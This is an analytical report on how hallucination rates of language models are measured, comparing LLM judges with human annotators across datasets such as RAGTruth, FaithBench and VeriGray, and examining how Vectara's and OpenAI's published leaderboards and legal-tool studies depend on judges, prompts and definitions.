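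GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the summaries. The two models and the original label did not all agree in 41 cases from QAGS-C and 242 from SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 SummEval cases to decide the correct label. They chose "hallucination" in 83% of the QAGS-C cases and 73% of the SummEval cases they reviewed.

Many of the original labels in these cases were already "hallucinated", so these percentages don't measure how often the original labels were wrong. The published results imply that the original labels marked 24 of the 41 QAGS-C summaries and 39 of the 100 SummEval summaries as hallucinated. The adjudicators marked 34 and 73. Adjudication raised the hallucination rate over the full datasets from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval. If the 142 SummEval cases that nobody adjudicated had changed in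 the same proportion, the SummEval rate would be about 23.5%.

The changes are much smaller than those on RAGTruth. Having three experts rather than two annotators may have helped, and so may SummEval's rule of flagging a summary if even one expert doubted it. Before discussion, the adjudicators agreed with each other on only 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, so some of their own labels are open to dispute.

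### Whether AI assistance biases the new labels

In most of these reviews, a language model chose which labels people would check, and in some it also supplied arguments. Reviewers may accept a fluent explanation that they would not have thought of themselves. The new labels would then be closer to the model's own labels without being more accurate, and this closer match would raise models' scores as judges.

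An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how large this effect on scores can be. They had a language model label the TRIVIA+ answers, and its labels matched the human ones only 74.9% of the time. They also tested an LLM judge that used a similar prompt with a few worked examples. Its accuracy was 73.8% against the human labels and 93.0% against the model's labels. This is an extreme case because the model made all the labels, but human labels partly influenced by a model could inflate scores in the same way.

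Of these studies, Atasoy and colleagues did the least to prevent this. Their adjudicators saw the original label and both models' verdicts and reasons, and worked from their own definitions of hallucination. When the two adjudicators could not agree, a majority vote that included both models decided the label.

Even so, the adjudicators didn't always follow the models. They favoured flags over clearances, whatever the source. When both models flagged a summary that the original label had cleared, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models cleared a summary that the original label had flagged, the adjudicators agreed with them in only 27 of 40. When GPT-5 Mini alone cleared a summary, they rejected its verdict in 18 of 19 cases. A flag may be more persuasive than a clearance because it points to specific words and gives a reason to doubt them.

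Seo and colleagues gave reviewers more ways to disagree with the model. Two people read each explanation and judged separately whether its reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. The researchers changed a label only if both reviewers accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable. They corrected the labels of 117 of the 344 items reviewed. For another 68, the reviewers upheld the original label and concluded that the model was wrong.

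However, the reviewers saw only the more convincing explanations. Four models had disagreed with the original label on about 40% of the items, and an automatic check then kept only the explanations that seemed complete, coherent and well reasoned. The reviewers initially agreed with each other on just 52.4% of the items, which suggests that the choice was often difficult. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the final ranking to avoid favoring them, but o1, which overtook MiniCheck, comes from the same company as two of them and may share some of their tendencies.

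Yu and colleagues had two people independently review each disputed response, but the reviewers knew that a model had flagged every label they were checking. The paper gives 1,546 both as the number of responses the model flagged and as the number whose annotations changed. If both figures are correct, the reviewers changed every annotation the model flagged. That could mean the original annotations were very incomplete, the reviewers deferred to the model, or both. The reviewers were also developing a detector, which they then tested on the revised labels.

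*Averaging Bias* has the strongest protection, because its reviewers could not see the models' verdicts or the original label. To check the models' accuracy, they labelled every sentence in randomly chosen summaries. But when they reviewed suspicious summaries, they had to label only the sentences that all five models had flagged, so they could guess that each was probably wrong. As in the other studies, the reviewers were among the researchers.

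The objection is weaker when a reader can easily verify the correction. Anyone can compare "100 passengers and 5 crew" with the article, no matter what drew their attention to the sentence. The objection matters more for generalizations and inferences, because the label depends on the reviewer's standard, and a persuasive explanation could shift that standard. More than half of the spans that Yu and colleagues added are generalizations or inferences.

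All of the model-assisted reviews also left most undisputed labels alone, so any error that both the annotators and the models made would remain. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of their 1,129 undisputed responses and found more than 98% of the labels correct, which means at most one mistake. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent among the rest.

None of these studies measured how strongly the models influenced the reviewers. A tester could measure this by having two groups of reviewers label the same items, with only one group seeing the models' explanations. The tester could also include some sound answers with plausible but false explanations of why they are wrong. The share of these false explanations that reviewers accepted would show how many of the new hallucination labels might come from persuasion.

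## How well AI judges agree with people

Reported agreement between AI judges and people ranges from perfect to little better than chance. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, checked 200 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels by hand and disagreed with none of them. Bao and colleagues tested 20 detector set-ups on FaithBench, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing scores 50%. Much of the difference comes from what the judges had to label and how the testers chose the items.

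*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) checked GPT-4o's labels for short answers in English and Arabic. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, a Google system that checks claims by searching the web. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a similar grader for ChatGPT responses. The table also includes FaithJudge, which shows the judge the errors that people have already marked in other summaries of the same article.

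| What the judge labelled | Judge | Evidence it saw | Items | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer, invented names | Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 200, random | manual check | 100% agreement |
| Correct, wrong or refusal, real names | Gemini 2.5 Flash | reference answer | 120, some with ambiguous answers | manual check | 83.3% agreement, kappa 0.75 |
| Short answers, English and Arabic | GPT-4o | reference answer | 180, half of them flagged by the judge | one annotator | 91.1% agreement, kappa 0.82 |
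| RAGTruth responses | GPT-6 Sol | source | 2,675, from the test set | two annotators, who agreed on 91.8% | balanced accuracy 82.7% |
| FaithBench summaries | best of 20 set-ups | source | 750, chosen because detectors disagreed | two or more annotators, alpha 0.58 to 0.75 | balanced accuracy 62.3% |
| FaithBench summaries, clear cases | o3-mini with FaithJudge | source and nine labelled summaries | 599 | as above, alpha 0.75 | balanced accuracy 84.0% |
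| VeriGray sentences, clear cases | GPT-5 | source | about 1,800 | one annotator, then a second reviewer | balanced accuracy 82.5% |
| Claims in biographies | SAFE | web search | about 16,000 | crowdsourced annotators | 72% agreement |
| Claims in ChatGPT responses | OpenAI's grader | web search | not stated | human checkers | 75% agreement |

The results in the last column are on different scales. Ding and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 imply that it agreed with the annotators on about 90% of the clear VeriGray sentences, almost the same as GPT-4o's 91.1% on short answers. But only about one in six of the clear VeriGray sentences was unfaithful, so a judge that called every sentence faithful would have agreed with the annotators on more than 83%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.64 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

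GPT-5 missed about 87 of the 300 unfaithful sentences (29%) and wrongly flagged about 92 faithful ones. Because these two errors nearly cancel out, it would have reported almost exactly the right hallucination rate. DeepSeek-V3 was correct on 90% of the sentences it flagged, but it flagged so few that it would have reported a rate of 4% instead of 17%.

### Why some tests are easier than others

Lu and colleagues made up names, such as Dalete Systems for a company, and asked language models questions like who the company's chief executive was. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers and agreed with people 100% of the time. Any name a model gave was a hallucination, so the judge only had to tell an answer from a refusal. For questions about real people and companies, it also had to compare the answer with a reference, and agreement fell to 83.3%. That sample deliberately included questions whose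 answers are ambiguous or change over time.

GPT-4o's task in *CrossHallu* was closer to fact-checking, but it could rely largely on a reference answer. Its instructions were to accept paraphrases, flag any response with a clear factual error, never flag an expression of uncertainty, and trust the reference even if it contradicted popular belief. The answering models were told to be concise. The resulting kappa of 0.82 is as high as the one Valjakka and colleagues found between two people labelling similar short answers (0.81).

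The sampling makes the result harder to generalize. For each of six answering models and three question sets, Alansari and colleagues drew five answers that GPT-4o had flagged and five that it had cleared. The equal split stops a judge from scoring well just by giving the more common label. However, GPT-4o flagged most of the answers in the full data, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 16 disagreements were flags and how many were clearances. If all 16 were flags, only 82% of GPT-4o's flags would be right, while all of its clearances would be right. Agreement on the full data could therefore be anywhere from about 82% to 100%, before allowing for chance variation in the sample.

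FaithBench's sample is the opposite, because its developers kept articles whose summaries five detectors disagreed about. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows how much the choice of sample matters by running the same judges with the same prompt on four datasets.

| Balanced accuracy | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
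| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

GPT-4o was one of the five detectors, so the selection was bound to lower its score, because whenever detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them is wrong. But o3-mini had no part in choosing the articles and still did 12 to 20 points worse on FaithBench than on the other datasets, so the summaries are hard for judges in general. The FaithBench result is better read as a stress test than as an estimate of how a judge performs on ordinary summaries.

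FaithBench's disputed labels explain little of the low scores. The 62.3% comes from counting "questionable" summaries as hallucinated and "benign" ones as sound. The later paper scored the judges only on clear cases, without either group, but the trained detectors barely improved. TrueTeacher rose from 52.9% to 53.3%, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open from 52.0% to 52.6%. These detectors were missing clear hallucinations. Bao and colleagues likewise found that for nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were summaries with unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labeled consistent.

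Some detectors did much better when they checked each claim separately, probably because a single wrong detail has little effect on the score for a whole paragraph. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy on FaithBench's clear cases was 66.7% when another model first split the summaries into claims, 14 points higher than when it read them whole. But on AggreFact, which contains summaries by older models, splitting lowered the same detector's score from 76.6% to 73.2%.

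### Showing the judge errors that people have marked

FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, and FaithJudge uses nine of them to help judge the tenth. The language model receives the article and those nine summaries, along with the spans that annotators marked, each span's label and the related passages in the article. If the Harwick bridge story were in the set, the judge might receive another summary in which annotators had flagged "cracks in three supports". That would prompt it to check the number of supports in the new one.

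With these examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the clear cases, compared with 68.8% for the best judge using an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%. The small model Llama-3.1-8B didn't benefit, scoring about 61% either way. With more labelled summaries, o3-mini caught more hallucinations but raised slightly more false alarms.

FaithJudge missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. On these 599 summaries, its verdicts give a hallucination rate of 58%, compared with 66% from the human labels. Its agreement with those labels is a kappa of about 0.64, somewhat below the alpha of 0.75 among the annotators after discussion. It was unreliable on the disputed cases, flagging 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones.

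When all three kinds of hallucination counted, FaithJudge's ranking of the ten summarizing models was also closer to the annotators' ranking than Vectara's leaderboard was. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the annotators, and the leaderboard put 16. The comparison gives FaithJudge an advantage, because the leaderboard ranks models on a wider set of articles, not just the 75 difficult ones.

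These results show that the same model can judge hard summaries much better when it is also given other models' summaries of the same article with their mistakes labelled. The experiment doesn't establish why these examples help. Different models often make the same mistake about an article, so a labelled summary may contain the answer. The same annotators also generally labelled all ten summaries of an article, so the judge may be learning the annotators' habits, including any errors they tend to make.

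Showing the judge labelled summaries of other articles could help separate these explanations. A related test suggests that such examples would help a strong model much less. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o three labelled examples from other articles, and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) barely changed, from 0.461 to 0.455. The task was different, since the judge had to distinguish true additions from false ones, but the result fits the idea that FaithJudge's gains come mainly from information about the particular article.

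FaithJudge is hard to use on new documents because people must first label several summaries of each one. Checking one summary of a contract by hand would take far less time than labelling nine others. The method makes more sense for a leaderboard, where people can label summaries of a fixed set of articles once and then use them to test many models. Even there, a newer model may make mistakes that don't appear in any of the labelled summaries. The 84.0% comes from judging summaries by the same ten models that supplied the examples, so it doesn't show how well FaithJudge judges a model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

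### Which errors judges miss

Judges have particular trouble with statements that are true but not in the source. The 82.5% for GPT-5 on VeriGray leaves out the roughly 10% of sentences that depend on outside knowledge or have more than one reading. Every model that Ding and colleagues prompted to identify those sentences found few of them. When the judges got outside-knowledge sentences wrong, they usually treated them as supported by the document.

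Ding and colleagues then let GPT-5 search the web pages that the annotators had used. With search, it was right more often when it labelled a sentence as dependent on outside knowledge, but it didn't find more such sentences, possibly because it doesn't detect when it is relying on its own knowledge and so doesn't look for that knowledge.

Qi and colleagues tested this weakness more directly with a benchmark, FHSumBench. They took news summaries that earlier annotators had approved and inserted short descriptions of people or places into some of them. In a summary about a murder charge in Belfast, a true addition was "a city of the United Kingdom" and a false one was "a city in America". The benchmark has 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with none. The judge had to label each summary as faithful to the article or not, and as factually correct or not. The table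 shows how often GPT-4o got both labels right.

| Prompt | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 40.5% | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| "Think step by step" | 21.8% | 94.4% | 73.4% |

GPT-4o almost always recognized the false additions but handled the true ones poorly. Asking it to reason step by step left its overall accuracy at 60%, but it accepted more of the clean summaries and identified fewer of the true additions. In 19 of the 30 errors that Qi and colleagues examined under the second prompt, GPT-4o found no hallucination because it either relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added phrase came from the article.

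Some wrong labels in this test wouldn't change a faithfulness rate, because a judge that mistakes a true addition for a false one still flags the summary. The 50.6% for clean summaries may also understate the judge's accuracy, since some of the original summaries could contain true additions that Qi and colleagues didn't remove. But the same gap appears in real model output. On the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had people annotate, GPT-4o correctly classified 84% of the false hallucinations and 50% of the true ones.

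Subtle errors are also harder to catch than obvious ones. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu and colleagues tested judges on 9,852 items from six datasets and broke down the results by error type. The table shows the share of errors that two of the judges caught.

| Error | Perplexity Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, at least one evident error | 71% | 95% |
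| RAGTruth, subtle errors only | 42% | 78% |
| RAGTruth, one marked span | 57% | 91% |
| RAGTruth, three or more marked spans | 96% | 99% |
| Self-contradiction in an added sentence | 91% | 93% |
| Self-contradiction in a rewritten sentence | 32% | 53% |

A judge can look better on a weak model's output than on a strong model's, because a response with several errors gives it several chances to detect one. Perplexity Decider had a balanced accuracy of 85% on RAGTruth responses from Llama-2 models but only 54%, barely above chance, on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol did about equally well on both groups (78% and 80%). Testing a judge on an older model's answers therefore doesn't show that it will work on the newest model's.

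GPT-6 Sol was most accurate at checking claims against a source or against facts about the world, with a balanced accuracy of about 82% for each. It scored 77% at detecting contradictions within a text and 79% at judging whether a response had followed its instructions. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. It scored 92.6% at spotting fabricated facts in a dataset where GPT-4o had planted the errors, but 68.4% in one where people had marked errors in real model responses. Planted errors may make judges look more accurate than they would be in practice, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

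A judge's confidence is only a rough guide to which labels people should check. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. Passing uncertain cases to another judge can still help. Liu and colleagues had Perplexity Decider label the RAGTruth responses and sent its least confident cases to a second decision model, which raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%. They chose how many cases to pass on using the same data they used to measure accuracy, but choosing the number on separate data reduced the gain by at most half a percentage point.

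### Checking long answers by web search

When a long answer has no source document to check against, the judge has to find its own evidence. SAFE was an early attempt to automate this. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and discards those that aren't relevant to the question. It then runs a series of Google searches for each remaining claim and judges whether the results support it.

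Wei, Yang and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with existing human labels for about 16,000 claims in model-written biographies. The labels matched on 72% of the claims. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves and concluded that SAFE was right in 76 cases, the human annotators in 19, and neither in the other five. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

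If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be about 93% accurate by these figures and the annotators about 77%. But the original annotators had checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use the whole web. An annotator who correctly found that Wikipedia didn't support a claim would be counted as wrong if another website did. Some of SAFE's apparent advantage therefore comes from checking against different sources.

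OpenAI's grader also searches the web for evidence. People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted from responses, and their verdicts matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

The 75% agreement figure can't be used to correct OpenAI's published error rates, because OpenAI doesn't give the validation sample's size or composition. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% to 12.9% of claims were incorrect, depending on the model. If the validation sample had a similar mix, claims that the grader flagged and people accepted could account for at most about 13 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. The rest would have to be claims that people rejected and the grader accepted, which is hard to reconcile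 with the grader finding more errors than people did. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged claims, or people may have had the option of saying they were unsure.

### Who is right when the judge and the human label disagree

The results for SAFE and OpenAI's grader both seem to suggest that the AI is usually right when it disagrees with people. Seo and colleagues' results are less favourable to the AI. Their reviewers examined labels that language models had disputed, and sided with the models in about a third of cases and with the original label in a fifth. They judged the rest ambiguous, which isn't an available verdict in a test that requires choosing one side.

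When an AI judge and human annotators disagree, the direction of the disagreement matters more than who made the judgment. Human annotators often overlook errors in long texts, so an AI judge that flags text they passed may well have found a real error. Yu and colleagues' re-annotation of RAGTruth added many hallucinations, so many of GPT-6 Sol's apparent false alarms on that dataset could be correct.

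There is less reason to trust a judge when it clears something a person flagged than when it flags something a person cleared. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators accepted the models' flags more readily than their clearances. The models' reasons may have swayed them, but tests with planted errors support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Sol passed 31% of 449 documents in which researchers had planted a contradiction, and 28% of 120 responses with a planted factual error. Careless annotation can't explain those misses, because the errors were known to be there.

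Even so, an extra flag isn't necessarily a real error. In the second of those tests, GPT-6 Sol flagged about 12% of the 1,124 responses with no planted error, or roughly 135 responses. That is more than the 86 planted errors it found. Some of these responses may contain mistakes that nobody planted, but someone would have to check them to know.

Ding and colleagues used disagreements in this more cautious way when they built VeriGray. Five language models checked the sentences that annotators had labelled as clearly faithful or unfaithful, and the annotators reviewed any label that at least one model disputed. Only the annotators could change a label. GPT-5 was one of the five models, and the annotators had already reconsidered every one of these labels that it disputed, so its later score of 82.5% may be slightly inflated.

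## What published leaderboards and company reports show

Public leaderboards sometimes change their judge or their documents while listing the same models. When only one changes, comparing the published rates before and after shows its effect. In the clearest case, Vectara replaced the hallucination detector for its summarization leaderboard in 2024. Claude 2's hallucination rate then doubled and GPT-4's fell by two fifths, although neither model appears to have written new summaries.

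### The same summaries under a new detector

Vectara launched the leaderboard in November 2023 with the first version of its detector, HHEM. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* explains that the company asked each model to summarize about 1,000 documents without adding anything, then calculated each model's rate using only the documents that every model had summarized. The first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* reports 831 such documents.

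Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example of how the replacement detector differs from the old one. A passage about the film *Boyhood* doesn't say who directed or wrote it, but a summary of the passage names a director and a writer. The old detector gave the summary a nearly perfect score of 0.98, while the new one gave it 0.26, well below the threshold of 0.5.

The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists rates from the new detector. For six of the original models, the average summary length and the share of documents answered match the 2023 figures to the last decimal place, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the old summaries.

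| Model | HHEM-1.0 (2023) | HHEM-2.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

The new detector lowered the rates of the two OpenAI models and raised those of the other four, so no fixed adjustment could convert the old figures into the new ones. Claude 2's rate went from about three times GPT-4's to nearly ten times. Even so, only the two smaller Llama models, which had been 0.3 points apart, swapped places in the ranking.

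The set of articles may have changed slightly between editions. Both give 831 as the number of articles that every model summarized, but Vectara may not have updated that figure as the list grew from 12 models to more than 100. Still, a small change in the articles is unlikely to double one model's rate while cutting another's.

Some of the fall in the OpenAI models' hallucination rates may reflect fewer false alarms. HHEM-1.0 could process only 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a quarter of the leaderboard's articles had more than 424 words. If the old detector never received the end of an article, it would have found no support for claims drawn from that part.

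The change also reversed some published comparisons. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* promoted the company's small Neural Chat 7B as the leaderboard's best model, with a rate of 2.8% against 3% for the far larger GPT-4. With HHEM-2.1, Neural Chat's rate is 2.6% and GPT-4's is 1.8%. In March 2024, Vectara's *HHEM* (2024) ranked Claude 3 Opus slightly below Claude 3 Sonnet and warned readers not to read much into the difference. With the new detector, Opus has a rate of 10.1% and Sonnet 16.3%. Vectara may have collected new summaries from these models in the meantime, so the detector might not explain all of these shifts.

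By August 2025, 25 models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%. On 831 articles, that is about 5 to 16 flagged summaries, so changing a few verdicts could move a model many places in the ranking. The group included GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate was half a percentage point higher than that of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

Human labels suggest that several of these low rates are underestimates. FaithBench took its 75 difficult articles from this leaderboard, and its annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's summaries. Even if GPT-4o made no mistakes on the leaderboard's other articles, 30 out of 1,000 would be a rate of 3%, twice the 1.5% Vectara published. The same calculation gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a rate of at least 3.3%, compared with a published 1.9%. The model versions may differ slightly between the two projects, but the gap is consistent with HHEM's poor results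 on FaithBench.

### DeepSeek-R1 and true additions

In early 2025, Vectara scored the same summaries with several judges to test whether DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason this way. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* gives results from HHEM-2.1 and from pairs of LLM judges following the method of Google's FACTS Grounding test. It also includes OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, GPT-4o.

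| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Every judge gave R1 a higher hallucination rate than V3, but the gap was 10.4 points with HHEM and between 1.1 and 1.4 points with the LLM judges. For the OpenAI models, HHEM found more hallucinations in o1's summaries, while all three pairs of LLM judges found more in GPT-4o's. The LLM judges' rates for these two models differed by about five summaries in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

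To find out what HHEM was flagging, Vectara randomly picked 50 articles for which the detector had flagged the summary by only one of two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3. Five people reviewed the 100 summaries. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but 33 of R1's were benign in FaithBench's sense. For example, R1 correctly described a television programme as South Korean when the article gave only its title and hosts. Excluding the benign cases, R1 had 13 hallucinated summaries and V3 had 12.

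R1's summaries of these articles were much less faithful than V3's but may have been no more likely to contain false statements. The sample can't give an overall rate for either model, because Vectara chose only articles on which HHEM's verdicts differed. Press coverage didn't distinguish unsupported statements from false ones. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025) reported that R1 "makes up answers" at a significantly higher rate than comparable models, although most of the hallucinations that Vectara's reviewers found in R1's summaries were true statements that weren't in the articles.

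The review's published agreement rates also imply that people found hallucinations in 12 to 15 of the V3 summaries that HHEM had passed, or nearly a third of them. The share is probably lower for ordinary articles, because R1 had already made errors when summarizing most of the articles in the review.

Vectara concluded that HHEM detects benign hallucinations better than LLM judges do, but its comparison mostly measures how readily a judge flags true additions. On R1's summaries, HHEM agreed with the reviewers 88% of the time, and an LLM judge with a plain prompt agreed 14% of the time. A judge that flagged every R1 summary would have scored 92%, and one that flagged none 8%. The summaries had also been selected using HHEM's own verdicts.

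### The FaithJudge leaderboard

Vectara also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the LLM judge that is given human-labelled errors in other summaries of the same article. The leaderboard covers 72 FaithBench articles and 439 tasks from RAGTruth, including news summaries, question answering and business descriptions. The table compares some of its results with HHEM's August 2025 rates.

| Model | HHEM leaderboard | FaithJudge, all tasks | FaithJudge, FaithBench articles | FaithJudge, RAGTruth news |
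|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 1.1% | 8% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 10% | 29% | 7% |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 13% | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 16% | 40% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16% | 39% | 15% |
| Phi-4 | 4.7% | 17% | 44% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 28% | 44% | 13% |

Harder material explains part of the difference, but the judge matters too. The rate reported for Gemini 2.0 Flash implies that HHEM flagged about six summaries across 831 articles. FaithJudge flagged 21 across 72 articles from the same leaderboard. HHEM must therefore have passed most of the summaries that FaithJudge would flag, unless the model's newer summaries were much worse.

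The two leaderboards rank the 12 models in the FaithJudge paper similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. But a later list in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives R1-0528, an updated DeepSeek-R1, a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o (9.8% versus 15.9%). HHEM ranks these two models in the opposite order, with 7.7% for R1-0528 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. The leaderboards use different tasks, which may explain part of the reversal.

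The mix of tasks also affects the FaithJudge ranking. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, hallucinated in 12 of 150 news summaries and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14, but Phi-4's overall hallucination rate was more than twice as high. More than half of Llama 3.1 8B's hallucinated responses came from the business descriptions.

### New articles, a new prompt and a new detector

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the roughly 1,000 articles in its hallucination leaderboard with more than 7,700, because the leading models' hallucination rates had become too close to tell apart. Many models' rates rose sharply on the new articles.

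| Model | Old articles, HHEM-2.1 | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

The new articles probably explain much of these increases, so the increases don't show that the models got worse. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and include legal, medical and technical texts, and Vectara found higher rates on longer and more complex articles. Longer articles also allow longer summaries, which tends to raise a rate counted per summary.

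Vectara changed the prompt at the same time. The new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. Prompts can have a large effect. In the DeepSeek experiments, adding "Let's think step-by-step" cut V3's hallucination rate from 3.9% to 1.5%. The detector also changed; DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* identifies the current version as HHEM-2.3.

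Nobody can separate these effects using only the published rates. Running HHEM-2.3 on the old summaries, which Vectara released, would isolate the detector's effect. Outsiders can't run the older detector on the new material because Vectara keeps the new articles private.

The denominator also changed. The old leaderboard compared models on articles that all of them had summarized, while the new one scores each model on whichever articles it summarized. Suppose a model declines 5% of the articles and hallucinates on 4% of the rest. If it would have hallucinated on every article it declined, its rate on the full set would be 8.8%. Vectara publishes the answer rate so that readers can check for this, and its chart of the top 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

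Rates are therefore comparable only within one edition of the leaderboard, and only between models with similar answer rates.

### OpenAI's tests without web access

Company reports have the same problem when they combine several tests. Besides its figures for ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI published hallucination rates on three tests for seven models with web browsing turned off. Four of the models were versions of GPT-5. Two of the tests come from LongFact and ask for long answers. One asks about concepts, and the other asks about specific things such as people and events. The third test, FActScore, asks for biographies.

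The models' hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, from 1.1% to 9.6% on its questions about specific things, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on the biographies. The model with the 37.7% rate on biographies had a rate of only 2.3% on concepts, so its reported hallucination rate would depend heavily on the test.

These figures are useful for comparing models within one test. They can't be compared with the traffic figures to measure the benefit of browsing, because ChatGPT users ask different questions. They also can't be compared with Vectara's rates, which count whole summaries and check them only against a supplied article.

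### The dispute over legal research tools

Whether a company's advertising is accurate can also depend on how hallucination is defined. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford-led study of legal research tools, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. LexisNexis had advertised its linked legal citations as "hallucination-free".

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it was misgrounded, meaning it cited a source that didn't support its claim. They classed refusals and answers without supporting citations as incomplete. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it follows, so LexisNexis's promise about citations and the 17% hallucination rate the researchers reported for its product could both be true. A lawyer reading the advertisement might reasonably have expected more than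 links to real cases.

Thomson Reuters objected because the first version of the study tested its Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practice guides, instead of the Westlaw tool it sells for researching case law. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and in the revised study that tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal tools, 33%.

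The company also said that its own tests showed the tool was about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions its customers ask. The Stanford questions included deliberately difficult ones, such as questions with false premises, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The study's hallucination rates also depend on whether incomplete answers are counted. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had rates of about 17% across all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them. Among complete answers, the rates were roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI.

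### When a vendor tests its rivals

Blue Guardrails, which sells a hallucination detector, built a benchmark called PlaceboBench and used it to compare its product with six others. Seven language models each used official European Medicines Agency documents to answer 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages in the 483 answers. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports that between 24% and 65% of answers contained hallucinations, depending on the model. With 69 answers per model, each rate has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, so the best and worst models do differ, but the ranking in between is uncertain.

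The six rival detectors classified between 53.6% and 62.3% of the answers correctly, compared with 94.4% for the company's own detector. Blue Guardrails notes that flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time. Flagging none would therefore be right about 55% of the time, which is better than the lowest-scoring rival, Vectara's HHEM.

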